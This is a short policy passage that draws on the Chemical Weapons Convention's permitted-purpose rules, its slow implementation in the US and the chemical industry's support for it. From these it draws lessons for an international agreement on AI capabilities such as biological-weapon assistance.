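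The convention also offers a useful way to regulate general-purpose technology. It prohibits toxic chemicals unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Making a chemical for a weapon is therefore a violation even if the chemical also has ordinary uses. Governments could similarly allow a capable biology model but require its developer to control who can use its most dangerous abilities.

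The United States was slow to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the chemical industry supported it. It ratified the convention in April 1997 but did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and international inspectors did not begin visiting American commercial plants until May 2000. The Commerce Department collects companies' declarations under the convention, and it also used export controls against Anthropic's models in 2026. An AI agreement could build on the department's existing powers, but a similar three-year delay would make many technical thresholds obsolete.

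Chemical companies gave up almost nothing they wanted to sell. AI companies would be in a similar position under a rule against helping customers make biological weapons, since no developer depends on that business, and they might welcome a treaty that imposed the same testing costs on foreign competitors. Governments could probably win the industry's support for such a rule by offering access to markets and advanced chips. A limit on capability, however, would restrict the product itself. Governments should expect at least some companies to resist it, and would need the power to enforce it without the companies' consent.
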